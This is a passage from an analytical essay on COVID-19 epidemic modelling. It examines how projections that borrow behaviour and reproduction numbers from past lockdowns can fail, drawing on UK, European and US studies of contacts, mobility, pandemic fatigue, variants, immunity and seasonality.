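A somewhat weaker lockdown would still have been well worth starting early, as Ferguson also argues in his statement, provided it brought R below 1. But the benefit disappears if R is 1.05, which corresponds to a 67% cut in transmission instead of 75%.

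Knock and colleagues estimated that the epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than in the rest of England. The other regions therefore locked down at an earlier stage of their epidemics, yet transmission fell to a similar level everywhere, and phone data showed similar reductions in movement. So low local infection numbers did not make people comply less. This is imperfect evidence about the effect of an earlier lockdown, because people in every region saw the same national news, which would have been less alarming a week earlier.

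### Caution before the order

Some people started to isolate before the government told them to. Prospect's *Would an earlier lockdown have halved the death toll* describes how its writer took the children out of school and barely left home from a week before the lockdown.

Arnold and colleagues assumed that government measures caused both changes in growth, but their own dates give some reason to doubt this. The first slowdown appeared in test results only three to six days after 17 March, sooner than symptoms typically developed after infection, let alone led to a hospital test. Part of the slowdown therefore probably came from precautions that people took before 17 March, unless a change in testing caused it.

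A government can bring forward an order, but not the fear that made people cautious on their own. If the news from Italy and the first British deaths kept people at home in mid-March, official advice on 9 or 10 March might have had much less effect than the same advice a week later. Moving the whole slowdown a week earlier would then overstate the benefit of acting sooner.

### What happens after the lockdown

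An estimate that stops on 1 June or 1 July leaves out any later effects a smaller first wave would have had. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry did not suggest the death toll for the whole pandemic would have been lower.

Immunity is one reason for caution when moving a lockdown to another date. Knock and colleagues put R at 0.88 midway through England's second lockdown, and estimated that it would have been 1.05 without the immunity people had gained from the first wave. With half as much immunity, the same contacts would have given an R of about 0.97, and infections would have fallen very slowly. The team warned that an earlier first lockdown could lead to a larger second wave, though they said the government could have avoided this by bringing forward its autumn measures too. Whether an earlier lockdown would have prevented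 deaths or only postponed them therefore depends on the autumn policy one assumes.

The length of a lockdown affects the number of infections, and so does its date. Suppose infections grow by 50% a week without a lockdown and fall by 30% a week during one, and a lockdown covers four weeks out of eight. Starting from 1,000 infections a week, locking down immediately leads to about 4,700 infections in total, while locking down for the last four weeks leads to about 21,200. Both end at 1,216 infections a week, because the weekly changes are the same and their order doesn't affect the product. After the early lockdown, infections are already growing again and few people are immune. More people are immune after the late one, so the next wave grows more slowly.

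For a lockdown of fixed length, the earliest date is not always the best. *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths* compared different start dates for England's four-week second lockdown and found that the actual one, 5 November 2020, was roughly the date that prevented the most deaths.

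## Whether the same rules produce the same behaviour

Every projection from a proxy period assumes that similar rules will change behaviour as they did then. If people respond differently, the movement or contact levels borrowed from that period will be wrong, even if the virus, the season and the level of immunity are the same. But in India, people moved more in August 2021 than in December 2020 under similar rules. England's second lockdown allows a closer test, because one team projected its effect beforehand and then measured how much people's movement changed.

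### A Welsh proxy for an English lockdown

In October 2020 infections were rising throughout England despite three tiers of local restrictions. Northern Ireland and Wales had just begun short national lockdowns. Northern Ireland kept non-essential shops open and let up to ten people from two households mix. Wales closed those shops, told people to stay at home and banned households from mixing. In *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*, Nicholas Davies and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine used both lockdowns as proxies for one in England. They reported to policymakers on 31 October, the day the government announced a four-week lockdown for England.

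The team used Google's index to measure how much movement fell in Wales and Northern Ireland, and applied those reductions, rather than the resulting levels of movement, to England. It converted movement into contacts using the relationship between Google's figures and the CoMix survey. It then projected hospital admissions and deaths up to 31 March 2021 with a compartmental model fitted to data from each of England's seven health service regions.

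The English plan resembled the Welsh rules, with schools open, so the team made that its main scenario. It projected 36,800 deaths from 1 October (95% projection interval 34,900 to 38,800), compared with 48,600 if England kept only the tiers. At the end of November it repeated the calculation with mobility data from the English lockdown itself:

| Lockdown, with schools open | Estimated cut in R | 95% interval |
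|---|---|---|
| Wales | 32% | 25 to 39% |
| Northern Ireland | 22% | 15 to 27% |
| England, from its own mobility data | 22% | 15 to 29% |

Because people in England had reduced their movement by less than people in Wales under similar rules, Davies and colleagues concluded that there would be more deaths and hospital admissions than they had first projected. Their scenario for a Northern Irish lockdown, with the same 22% cut, gives an idea of how many more. In that scenario there were 41,500 deaths (39,600 to 43,400), so the lockdown would prevent about 7,100 deaths, compared with 11,800 in the Welsh scenario. The intervals for the two scenarios don't overlap. The choice of country changed the projected deaths by more than all the uncertainty the model allowed for within each scenario.

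The effect on infections is also large. If a 22% cut produced the R of 0.88 that Knock and colleagues estimated for the English lockdown, a 32% cut would have produced an R of about 0.77. With a generation interval of five days, infections would then have fallen to 23% of their starting level in four weeks, instead of 49%.

The team reran its projections with the weaker effect and reached the same main conclusion, that the lockdown would reduce deaths and pressure on hospitals compared with tiers alone. The comparisons of different start dates and lengths became less clear-cut, as one would expect, because timing matters less when a lockdown has a smaller effect.

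It is uncertain why the Welsh proxy was too strong. One possible reason is that the Welsh and Northern Irish lockdowns both overlapped with the half-term school holiday, when many parents take time off anyway. The holiday may have caused some of the drop in Welsh movement, and it could not have had the same effect in England's lockdown, which started after half-term.

The comparison used data on movement rather than infections, so the Alpha variant could not distort it. But the 22% cut in R was estimated from phone data, not observed directly.

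### Contacts in three English lockdowns

The contact survey is kinder to the premise. Gimma and colleagues compared average contacts in each period with those in the first lockdown:

| Period | Contacts at ages 18 to 59, relative to the first lockdown |
|---|---|
| First lockdown | 1.00 |
| Easing, June and July 2020 | 1.04 |
| Schools open, September and October 2020 | 1.42 |
| Second lockdown | 1.06 |
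| Easing, December 2020 | 1.29 |
| Third lockdown, schools closed | 0.88 |

A modeller who had assumed that adults would return to their contacts of spring 2020 would have been only 6% out in the second lockdown and 12% out in the third. Borrowing the percentage change would have gone badly wrong. The first lockdown cut contacts by well over half, while the second cut them by only a quarter from the level of the previous two months. (Ireland, which imposed its strictest rules, Level 5, more than once, allows a similar comparison, described later.)

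Even these modest differences between lockdowns would compound over a long projection. If R were proportional to adults' contacts, it would be 20% higher at the second lockdown's level of contact than at the third's.

Behaviour was much less repeatable when restrictions eased. Gimma and colleagues put June and July in the same category of rules as December, but adults had 24% more contacts in December. People remained cautious until August after the first lockdown, whereas their contacts rebounded quickly after the second. Christmas preparations may explain part of the difference. Davies and colleagues had mentioned that people might either stay cautious or return to normal after the November lockdown, but did not model either possibility.

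### How far compliance fades

A lockdown can also have a different effect in its eighth week than in its first. In *Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month*, Joshi and Musalem (2021) used Google's data on workplace visits to follow 93 countries through their first general stay-at-home order. Median visits were 36% below the pre-pandemic baseline at the start and fell by another 18 percentage points in two weeks. They then rose by about 3 points a week, although the orders remained in force.

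The median country reached its lowest mobility 18 days into the lockdown, about 50 points below its level in the two weeks before the lockdown. Within another four weeks, it had lost 30.1% of that reduction. Joshi and Musalem estimated from the trend that the median lockdown would lose its entire effect on mobility after 112 days.

Short proxy periods are a problem because they can end before movement recovers. The strict-lockdown projection in CoviHawkes repeated the average of the first 21 days of India's lockdown for months. In a typical country, a proxy of that length includes the fall in movement and its lowest point but none of the recovery. Suppose visits then recover from 60% below normal to 45% below. If contacts are proportional to visits, this recovery raises them by 38%, which is enough to lift R from 0.70 to 0.96.

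The study probably overstates fatigue. It measures from the lowest point, which is low partly by chance, so some rebound is likely. Joshi and Musalem reduced this problem by averaging over seven days. Their regressions also included only the day of the week and the time since the lockdown began. If people went back to work because deaths were falling, or because the government had reopened some workplaces without ending the stay-at-home order, the calculation would count this as fatigue. The figure of 112 days also holds only if the trend continued beyond the end of many of the lockdowns.

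Fatigue also occurred in countries with long lockdowns. Movement rebounded similarly in countries with lockdowns longer than 60 days and in those with shorter ones, although it had initially fallen further where lockdowns were longer.

Survey evidence is more mixed. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* analysed responses from 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany and found that those who felt more worn out by the recommendations reported following them less. In an experiment with 1,584 participants, increasing the demotivating side of fatigue also reduced intention to comply, so fatigue can be a cause of lower compliance and not just an excuse for it. However, reported intentions may differ from behaviour.

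*To what extent is alcohol consumption in social gatherings associated with observance* cites a US study in which adherence fell in every region between early April and late November 2020, most of all to social distancing. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which the length of a lockdown reduced public acceptance more than the extent or flexibility of its rules did. It also cites US surveys in which support for distancing fell between April and June 2020 and then stayed stable until November.

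Other studies found little or no decline in adherence. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* surveyed a Dutch cohort six times between December 2020 and March 2022, with 20,475 people in the analysis. Support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, but adherence stayed mostly stable. *Adhering to COVID-19 health guidelines* found no decline between two studies conducted five months apart in Israel, although a decline had been expected.

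The Israeli researchers also point out that stable adherence might not mean stable behaviour, because the government had relaxed many rules by their second study and people could take fewer precautions while still feeling that they were complying. A modeller needs the number of contacts, which adherence questions don't measure.

Adults in England had fewer contacts during the third lockdown than during either of the first two, which is difficult to explain by fatigue alone. People can tire of a lockdown while it lasts and still comply with the next one, particularly if hospitals are filling up again.

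### Fear as well as rules

People often cut their contacts when deaths rise, whether or not the government tells them to, and these precautions change the course of the epidemic. The epidemic modeller Alessandro Vespignani contrasts this with the weather, where "if we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway" (quoted in Northeastern University, 2025).

Low mobility in a proxy period therefore reflects fear as well as rules, as in the earlier example of a lockdown imposed while hospitals were full. Behaviour can also change during a projection that runs for months. Suppose a modeller measures behaviour when infections are low, and projects that infections will rise tenfold if it continues. People would probably become more careful long before infections had risen that far. If infections fall instead, people are likely to relax. Keeping behaviour fixed therefore tends to make both rising and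 falling curves too steep.

Bisin and Moro (2021), in *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior*, simulated this response in a city of 26,600 people. Everyone goes out as usual until 0.1% of the population is infected without symptoms. Beyond that, the share of people who go out is

(0.1% ÷ share infected)^0.12

This gives 76% when 1% are infected and 58% when 10% are. Some schools and workplaces also close voluntarily in a similar way. At the peak of the simulated epidemic, 32% of the population had an active infection, compared with 45% when people ignored the risk. The model is deliberately simple, but it shows that even a fairly weak response can lower a peak by more than a quarter.

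### The Lucas critique

Economists have long known this problem from their own forecasts. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that people's decisions depend on the conditions they face, including government policy, so a statistical relationship measured under one policy may change under another. Bisin and Moro quote Lucas's conclusion that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

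For a proxy period, the critique applies to the relationship between lockdown rules and the movement or contacts observed under them. That relationship formed under particular conditions, for instance when a lockdown was new and most people expected it to be short. A government that plans to lock down early every winter creates different conditions. Firms may invest in remote work, families may arrange visits around the expected dates, and people may be less afraid because an early lockdown keeps deaths low. The same rules can then change behaviour by more or by less than they did the first time.

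Bisin and Moro simulated a policymaker who makes this mistake. The government locks down when 3.5% of the population has an active infection, aiming to keep the peak below about 13%. Infections peak at only about 8%, because many people are staying at home out of caution. The policymaker notices that people are going out less and adjusts the model, but assumes that they will keep doing so after reopening, whatever happens to infections.

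The policymaker uses the adjusted model and waits to reopen until active infections fall to 1.1%. By then people are less worried, so they go out more than the model projects, and the second wave reaches 14% of the population.

The overshoot was small, at one percentage point above a target of 13%. In another version, where the lockdown started at 5%, the second peak was close to the target because a larger first wave had left more people immune, which offset most of the error. The error was more serious when the policymaker controlled nine neighbourhoods separately, with a peak of about 9% against a target of 6.3%. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on the circumstances. Bisin and Moro built the voluntary response into their simulation, so it cannot be used to measure how strong that response is in a real city.

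### Letting behaviour respond to deaths

A modeller can avoid fixing behaviour in advance by making it depend on the epidemic. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, give a simple version. The transmission rate β falls as daily deaths d rise:

β = β₀ ÷ (1 + ζd)

Here β₀ is the transmission rate when nobody is worried, and ζ sets how strongly people respond to deaths. If ζ is 0.05, ten deaths a day reduce transmission by a third.

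This feedback can hide the effect of a rule. Suppose there is no immunity and R would be 1.5 without rules or fear. Deaths rise until they reach ten a day, when fear brings R down to 1. A rule that cuts R by 20% would lower the starting value to 1.2, and with the same response to deaths, R would reach 1 at only four deaths a day. If a modeller measures R after deaths have levelled off, it is 1 with or without the rule, so the rule seems useless even though it has reduced daily deaths by 60%.

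Pant and colleagues compared three forms of this feedback with a model in which transmission never changes, using deaths in 19 US states and Washington, D.C. from March to July 2020. Each form fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places. The model without feedback gave lower estimates of R₀ in every place, with a median difference of 1.26 from one of the feedback models. It also overestimated the share of people who would eventually catch the virus, by a median of about 3 percentage points.

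Both errors occur because a model with constant transmission has to fit a single rate to both the fast growth before people reacted and the slower spread afterwards. That rate is too low for the early period and too high for the later one. But this comparison is of little use for judging proxy periods, because a modeller who uses one already accepts that behaviour changes.

The form of the feedback also matters when deaths are high. With ζ at 0.05 and 50 deaths a day, the formula above leaves 29% of normal transmission, while an exponential version leaves only 8%. Both may fit data from a mild wave but would then give very different projections for a severe one.

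Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, made the more relevant comparison, between models with behavioural feedback and a model that used mobility data. They fitted three models to deaths in the first wave in Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago and the South African province of Gauteng. The first converted Google's mobility data into contacts. In the second, susceptible people moved into a more cautious group when reported deaths rose, and later relaxed. The third reduced transmission as recent and cumulative deaths increased.

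The team then used each model to forecast deaths for the next four weeks, moved forward one week and repeated the process. They compared the models with a naive forecast, in which deaths stayed at their latest value. The scores below account for the whole range of each forecast, and a score under 1 means the model did better than the naive forecast.

| Model | Median score relative to the naive forecast | Forecasts that beat it |
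|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 0.64 | nearly 70% |
| Google mobility | 0.67 | 60% |
| Transmission falls with deaths | 0.83 | 58% |

The model with a cautious group performed best overall by a narrow margin, but the mobility model had the best median score in six of the nine places. The mobility model's lead over the cautious-group model was statistically clear only in Chicago, London and New York. The cautious-group model was clearly better in Bogotá, Gauteng and Madrid.

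Mobility can be a misleading guide to transmission, as it was in Bogotá and Gauteng. People there moved around less early in 2020 amid the worldwide emergency, and the mobility model estimated that R fell below 1 in March or April, but cases and deaths kept rising.

The comparison provides only limited evidence about proxy periods. The mobility model assumed that future movement would stay at its last observed level, rather than return to the level of an earlier lockdown. Gozzi and colleagues also tested it over only four weeks, which gives behaviour less time to change than a projection lasting several months. A longer test might favour feedback more strongly, or expose errors in how the feedback is modelled.

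Models that forecast about equally well can also give very different estimates of R₀. For Santiago, the mobility model gave an R₀ of 4.20, but the two feedback models gave 1.87 and 1.77. Using one model's estimate in another would produce meaningless results.

### The case for a fixed proxy

The feedback models that Gozzi and colleagues tested can't replace a proxy period, because none of them separates precautions that people choose from those that a government orders. They can forecast what will happen if people and governments keep reacting to deaths as they have in the past. To project the return of a particular lockdown, a modeller would have to add a separate effect for the rules, and would probably estimate it from a past period when those rules applied.

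Some economic models represent how societies choose restrictions. In *Macroeconomic consequences of pandexit*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2021) modelled 27 economies in which society chooses its level of mobility by weighing deaths against lost economic activity. Because restrictions in the model both respond to the epidemic and affect it, the model is better suited to forecasting how countries will react than to comparing rules a government might impose. It also relies on past relationships, and Rungcharoenkitkul warned that the link between mobility and economic output might weaken as businesses adapted to restrictions, or strengthen if restrictions caused bankruptcies.

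The response to deaths is hard to estimate early in an epidemic, when governments most want projections. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024) tested this in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, using simulated epidemics whose true parameters they knew. Their estimates of the behavioural parameters were biased when they used data from only the first wave, even with accurate disease data and a well-structured model. Society reacts to changing risks with a delay about as long as a wave, so one wave does not contain enough information about the reaction.

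More data don't fully solve the problem, because people's response to the epidemic can change. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling* found that people's sensitivity to the state of the epidemic varied with cumulative deaths, vaccination coverage and signs of fatigue. The Lucas critique therefore also applies to feedback models, which assume that the same number of deaths, rather than the same rules, produces the same behaviour.

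*Decline in mitigation readiness facilitated second waves of SARS-CoV-2* (Wirtz, 2021) models 20 regions, mostly European countries and US states, in which people balance the deaths they could avoid against the burden of keeping apart. When their willingness to restrict contacts stayed at its spring 2020 level, the model's second-wave peaks in deaths were too low by a factor of about three on average. Letting that willingness decline after the first lockdown brought the peaks to roughly the right height, though some were mistimed by up to ten weeks. The decline may also have made up for other causes of a worse winter that the model left out.

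Gozzi and colleagues acknowledge that reporting errors or a more transmissible variant can look like a change in behaviour in a feedback model. Measured mobility gives at least some independent evidence of what people did.

A fixed proxy also makes its main assumption easy to see and dispute. An official can ask whether people in England will really stay at home as much as people in Wales did, but few could judge whether ζ should be 0.02 or 0.05. The simpler method is reasonable for a projection of a few weeks, made when fear and infection levels resemble those of the proxy period, but it is much harder to defend for a projection of several months in which infections rise or fall a great deal.

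Using more than one proxy improves projections with little extra effort. Movement in England fell by an amount between the reductions in Wales and Northern Ireland, so the two lockdowns together gave a fair range even though the preferred one was too optimistic. The Welsh scenario with schools open projected between 34,900 and 38,800 deaths, and including the Northern Irish scenario raised the top of that range to 43,400.

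## Whether the same behaviour produces the same spread

Even if people move and meet in a repeat lockdown exactly as they did the first time, a projection from a proxy period still assumes that the same movement or contact produces the same transmission. The virus, people's immunity, the season and the risk from an ordinary meeting can all change while the number of meetings stays the same.

### Correcting an old value of R

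A modeller who borrows R from a past period can correct it for each change:

Future R = past R × contact ratio × transmissibility ratio × susceptibility ratio × season ratio

Each ratio divides the future value by the value in the proxy period. The contact ratio compares how many contacts people have, and the transmissibility ratio compares how easily the virus passes at each contact. The susceptibility ratio compares the share of the population that can still be infected, and the season ratio compares the effect of the time of year.

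Take a lockdown that held R at 0.8 when hardly anyone was immune. It returns at the same time of year and produces the same contacts, but a new variant is 60% more transmissible and 15% of people have become immune:

0.8 × 1 × 1.6 × 0.85 × 1 = 1.09

With the corrected reproduction number, infections grow under the same lockdown. Starting from 1,000 infections, the old value of 0.8 gives 107 in the tenth generation, while the corrected value gives about 2,300. People would need to have 8% fewer contacts than in the first lockdown to keep infections level.

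The method described earlier, which multiplies today's R by a ratio of contacts, avoids most of these corrections because today's R already reflects the current virus, immunity and season. But it can miss a variant that is still rare. Suppose R is 0.9 for the old virus and 1.44 for a variant that causes 10% of infections. The average is 0.954, so total infections are falling. Starting again from 1,000 infections, a modeller who keeps that average would project about 620 in the tenth generation, but the variant alone would cause about 3,800.

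### When the factors can be multiplied

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each one changes R by the same proportion whatever the others are. This assumption can fail within households. If an infected person already passes the virus to 70% of the people they live with, a variant that is 60% more transmissible cannot infect 60% more of them, because that would be 112% of the household. A variant may therefore have a smaller advantage in a strict lockdown, when a larger share of contacts happen at home.

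The susceptibility ratio also assumes that immunity is spread evenly. If 15% of people are immune after a first wave, R may have fallen by more than 15%, because those with the most contacts tend to be infected first. Vaccination can reduce R by less than the share of people it makes immune if it starts with older people who meet few others.

Some changes affect two ratios. A variant that partly escapes immunity makes people susceptible again and may also be more transmissible. Winter makes people meet indoors, which raises the risk of each meeting, but it can also change how many people they meet. If the contact ratio includes the change in the number of meetings, the season ratio should cover only the change in risk, or the modeller will count part of the effect twice.

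### Mobility and transmission after spring 2020

Most modellers had only phone data from which to calculate the contact ratio. Nouvellet, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission*, tested how closely such data tracked R in 52 countries up to 25 October 2020. They estimated R once from deaths alone and once from Google's and Apple's mobility data, using the equation

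R = R₀ × e^(−β(1 − m))

Here m is mobility as a share of its pre-pandemic peak, and β sets how strongly transmission responds to mobility. The team also tried a version in which R₀ and β could change once, on a date estimated from the data, and it fitted substantially better in 42 of the 52 countries. In a typical country with such a change, mobility accounted for 74% of the variation in R before the change and 30% afterwards.

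In the UK, the relationship between mobility and R began to change in the second half of May 2020. Before then, mobility had to fall by 43% to bring R down to 1. Afterwards, a fall of 18% was enough. If R₀ was 3, the spring equation would give an R of about 2.0 for the 15% reduction in mobility on 25 October, but Nouvellet and colleagues estimated it at 1.07.

They attribute the change to precautions that people kept taking after they began to travel again, such as keeping their distance, and to measures such as contact tracing. Part of the drop from 74% to 30% may be statistical, because if mobility and R both vary less after a lockdown, random noise makes up more of the remaining variation. But noise would not explain why R was so much lower at the same level of mobility.

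The link also weakened in the United States. *Evaluating the reliability of mobility metrics from aggregated mobile phone data* (Kishore, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) compared phone location data with R in 1,396 counties. Changes in travel into a county had the strongest association with R, with a coefficient of 0.757 up to about early April 2020 and 0.315 after that. The model uses logarithms, so halving travel into a county went with an R about 41% lower in the first period and 20% lower in the second, with the other mobility measures held constant. These figures apply to urban counties. The model fitted rural counties so much worse that the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

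Travel into a county may have become less important even if precautions did not change. *The limits of human mobility traces to predict the spread of COVID-19* distinguishes between travellers bringing a virus to new places and movement creating more contacts within a place. Once the virus is circulating everywhere, a few more infected visitors make little difference.

Bergman and Fishman (2023), in *Correlations of mobility and Covid-19 transmission in global data*, found a similar weakening across 99 countries over the summer of 2020, especially in Europe and Asia. The association was also weaker where governments required masks. On average, R was only 0.05 to 0.07 lower for each 10-point reduction in mobility. At that rate, a 60-point reduction would lower R by about 0.4, far less than the fall in the first wave. However, their regressions control for trends over time, which may have absorbed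 some of the effect of the spring lockdowns.

### Half the movement, a quarter of the infections

The same total movement can also spread the virus to different extents, depending on which trips people give up. Halving visits can cut contacts to a quarter, but only if people reduce all their activities about equally, as Paltra, Bostanci and Nagel (2024) point out in *The effect of mobility reductions on infection growth is quadratic*.

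Suppose people divide their time outside the home equally between two identical activities. Halving attendance at both cuts infections to a quarter. Closing one and leaving the other fully open also halves time outside the home, but the open activity is as crowded as before, so infections fall only by half. Starting from an R of 3.0, halving attendance at both would give 0.75 and closing one would give 1.5. A projection based on a proxy period with the same mobility index but a different mix of closures could therefore be wrong about whether infections will grow.

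Paltra and colleagues found that the squared relationship, combined with temperature, fitted German data from March to December 2020. They note that the effect could be stronger than quadratic if people who go out less also take other precautions, such as wearing masks. In that case mobility would also be a proxy for those precautions, and the relationship would change if people stopped taking them.

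The contact surveys give some support to squaring mobility. Prestige and colleagues recommend it over unadjusted mobility for modellers without survey data, although their fitted straight line predicted contacts better than either. They also fitted a curve with a squared term, which matched the UK's first year more closely than the straight line. When they added the second year, the curve's typical error for contacts outside home, work and school was 0.56, against 0.23 for the line, measured as a contribution to R. So the model that fits a proxy period best is not necessarily the best one for projecting later periods.

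### The effects of restrictions in two waves

Some modellers take a restriction's effect on R directly from earlier estimates, without modelling movement or contacts. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) estimated such effects for the first wave, using cases and deaths in 41 countries from January to May 2020. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) did the same for the second wave, in 114 regions of seven European countries from August 2020 to January 2021. The two teams shared several members. The table gives the percentage cut in R, with 95% intervals in brackets.

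| Measure | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| All measures studied | 77% (67 to 85%) | 66% (61 to 69%) |
| Closing schools and universities | 38% (16 to 54%) | 7% (4 to 10%) |
| Limiting gatherings to 10 people | 42% (17 to 60%) | small |
| Banning all gatherings | not estimated | 26% (18 to 32%) |
| Closing most non-essential businesses | 27% (−3 to 49%) | 35% (29 to 41%) |

The categories do not match exactly, and the first-wave intervals are wider partly because they include differences between countries. In this comparison, business closures do not appear less effective than in the first wave, although Sharma and colleagues say they were. The decline in the effectiveness of school and university closures is much too large to dismiss.

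Sharma and colleagues think closing schools prevented fewer infections in the autumn of 2020 than in March mainly because schools had since introduced measures such as distancing, ventilation, testing and smaller groups. In March, schools had almost no protection against the virus. The early closures may also have alarmed the public into being careful elsewhere, an effect that would be hard to repeat.

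The team considered other explanations. Immunity was still too low to matter much, and including it in the model did not change the estimates. Lower compliance may have weakened rules for individuals, such as limits on visits between households, but it is less likely to explain the results for school and business closures. Testing found a growing share of infections during the first wave, which should have made the first-wave effects look smaller than they were.

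The values of R support the explanation based on the starting point. In the first wave, restrictions brought R down from an average peak of between 3.3 and 3.8 to a low of 0.7 or 0.8. In the second, R fell from 1.7 to 0.7. R reached almost the same low in both waves, although the percentage cuts were very different. A modeller who applied the first-wave cut of 77% to an R of 1.7 would have projected 0.39. Assuming that R would fall to its first-wave low would have worked much better, as in the earlier example of people who had already halved their contacts by choice.

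Sharma and colleagues also tested both sets of estimates on a third wave, in six European countries between January and May 2021. When governments introduced or lifted measures, the first-wave estimates overstated the change in R by 18 percentage points on average, and the second-wave estimates by only 2. An error of 18 points can make a growing epidemic appear to shrink in a projection. If a set of rules actually cuts R by 30%, from 1.5 to 1.05, a modeller who expects a 48% cut will project 0.78.

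This is good evidence for choosing a recent proxy period, but Alpha was spreading at the time, and if it arrived in a country just as new rules began, it would have hidden some of their effect. The most recent estimates will not always be the best. Sharma and colleagues expected restrictions to have larger effects again if people and organisations dropped their precautions.

### Why estimates of policy effects are uncertain

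In the first wave, governments introduced most measures almost at once. For a typical measure in a typical place, 83% of the other measures there started within the same 10 days, compared with 23% in the second wave. When two measures always start together, no statistical method can separate their effects on R. For this reason, Brauner and colleagues reported a single combined effect for closing schools and closing universities.

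The effects of other pairs of measures could be separated because countries did not all act in the same order. For each pair, the data contained an average of 504 days, added up across countries, when one measure was in force without the other. Even so, the interval for the reduction in R from closing schools and universities runs from 16% to 54%. If R is currently 1.2, closing them could lower it to anywhere between 1.01 and 0.55.

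Each estimate also depends on which other measures were in force. In the first-wave study, a stay-at-home order cut R by only 13%, but this is its additional effect, since nearly every country that issued one had already closed schools and businesses and banned gatherings. A modeller who used the 13% for an order issued with schools and businesses open would probably underestimate the effect.

To combine measures, Brauner and colleagues multiply the shares of transmission that remain. Limiting gatherings to 10 people, closing schools and universities, and closing high-risk businesses such as bars (an 18% cut) would bring an R₀ of 3.3 down to

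3.3 × 0.58 × 0.62 × 0.82 = 0.97

If a model multiplies R by a factor for each measure, a measure prevents fewer infections when R is already low, which is plausible. But the model also keeps each factor fixed over time, which proved a poor assumption for schools in the second wave.

The estimated effects of restrictions also depend on the choice of model. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, compared models from Imperial College, including one based only on restrictions and another based only on mobility. They call the estimated effects "non-robust and highly model-dependent". Brauner and colleagues were more confident in their own estimates. They repeated their analysis under 206 conditions, and in 96% of them the estimated reduction in R from closing schools and universities was more than 35%.

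Both conclusions can be right, because varying the settings of one model may not reveal errors that all its versions share. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* reanalysed Brauner and colleagues' data with its own, fairly similar model and found generally smaller effects but a very similar ranking. A ranking can help a government choose which measure to try first, but a projection needs the sizes of the effects, which are less certain.

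Brauner and colleagues warned against using their results without qualification to predict the effect of lifting a measure. They ended each country's data at its first major reopening because schools often reopened with smaller classes and distancing rules. Their estimates therefore provide no direct evidence about reopening.

### How much more transmissible Alpha was

A new variant can make an old R obsolete within weeks. Alpha spread in England during the lockdown of November 2020, although people in the areas where it was common had about as many contacts as people elsewhere. Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*, measured its advantage in several ways (B.1.1.7 is Alpha's technical name):

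| Method | Increase in R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic sequences, UK | 77% | 73 to 81% |
| Local values of R in England, adjusted for rules, mobility and other changes over time | 43% | 38 to 48% |
| The same, without the adjustment for other changes | 57% | 52 to 62% |
| Transmission model, England | 82% | 43 to 130% |
| Genetic sequences, Denmark | 55% | 45 to 66% |

Several of these intervals are narrow but do not overlap, so any one of them understates the real uncertainty. The team's overall range was 43% to 90%. In the example with an old R of 0.8 and 15% of people immune, that range gives a new R between 0.97 and 1.29. Infections would slowly decline at 0.97 but grow 13-fold in ten generations at 1.29.

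Some of the uncertainty comes from the generation interval. The genetic data show only that Alpha's daily growth rate was 0.104 higher than that of the previously dominant variant. Davies and colleagues converted this into R with an interval of 5.5 days:

e^(0.104 × 5.5) = 1.77

With the 4.35 days that Xu and colleagues found for Alpha in the field, the same growth rate would mean an advantage of only 57%.

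A variant can also grow faster without having a higher R, if each infection leads to the next one sooner. Distancing would then control it more easily. Davies and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it fitted poorly, because Alpha's share of infections should then have fallen under the strict rules of late December. Higher transmissibility fitted best, but a longer infectious period also fitted well, and the data could not single out one mechanism in every region. (The team's projections for early 2021, described later, allowed for Alpha's advantage.)

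### Immunity and season

The susceptibility ratio can affect spread as much as a new variant. If antibodies gave complete protection, the Indian surveys described earlier would imply a ratio of 0.42 over about six months, enough to offset a variant more than twice as transmissible.

Protection is usually incomplete, and modellers have to allow for that. Davies and colleagues assumed in their projections that vaccination cut the chance of infection by 60%. If half the population has had such a vaccine and nobody has other immunity, the susceptibility ratio is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. Treating every vaccinated person as immune, as CoviHawkes did, gives 0.50. If R would be 1.6 without immunity, the first ratio reduces it to 1.12 and the second to 0.80.

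The effect of season is harder to measure because rules, immunity and variants also change over a year. To avoid this problem, *Inferring Seasonal Modulation of Early SARS-CoV-2 Transmissibility* compares how fast the virus first spread in 118 countries and uses their climates to estimate how R₀ would vary over a year. The average seasonal amplitude in 77 temperate countries was 0.064. If this means 6.4% above and below the annual average, R in midwinter is about 1.14 times its midsummer value. A lockdown that held R at 0.80 in July would then hold it at about 0.91 in January. The amplitude was larger further from the equator. The estimate relies on differences between countries, which may have causes other than climate.

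Weather may have a larger effect from one place or week to another. *Meteorological factors and non-pharmaceutical interventions explain local differences in the spread* compares 116 Austrian regions and reports that cold, dry air, cloud and rain, combined with no limits on public events, doubled transmission compared with regions with better weather. This figure includes the effect of the missing limits, so it would be too high to use as a season ratio.

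### Forecasts from mobility over ten days

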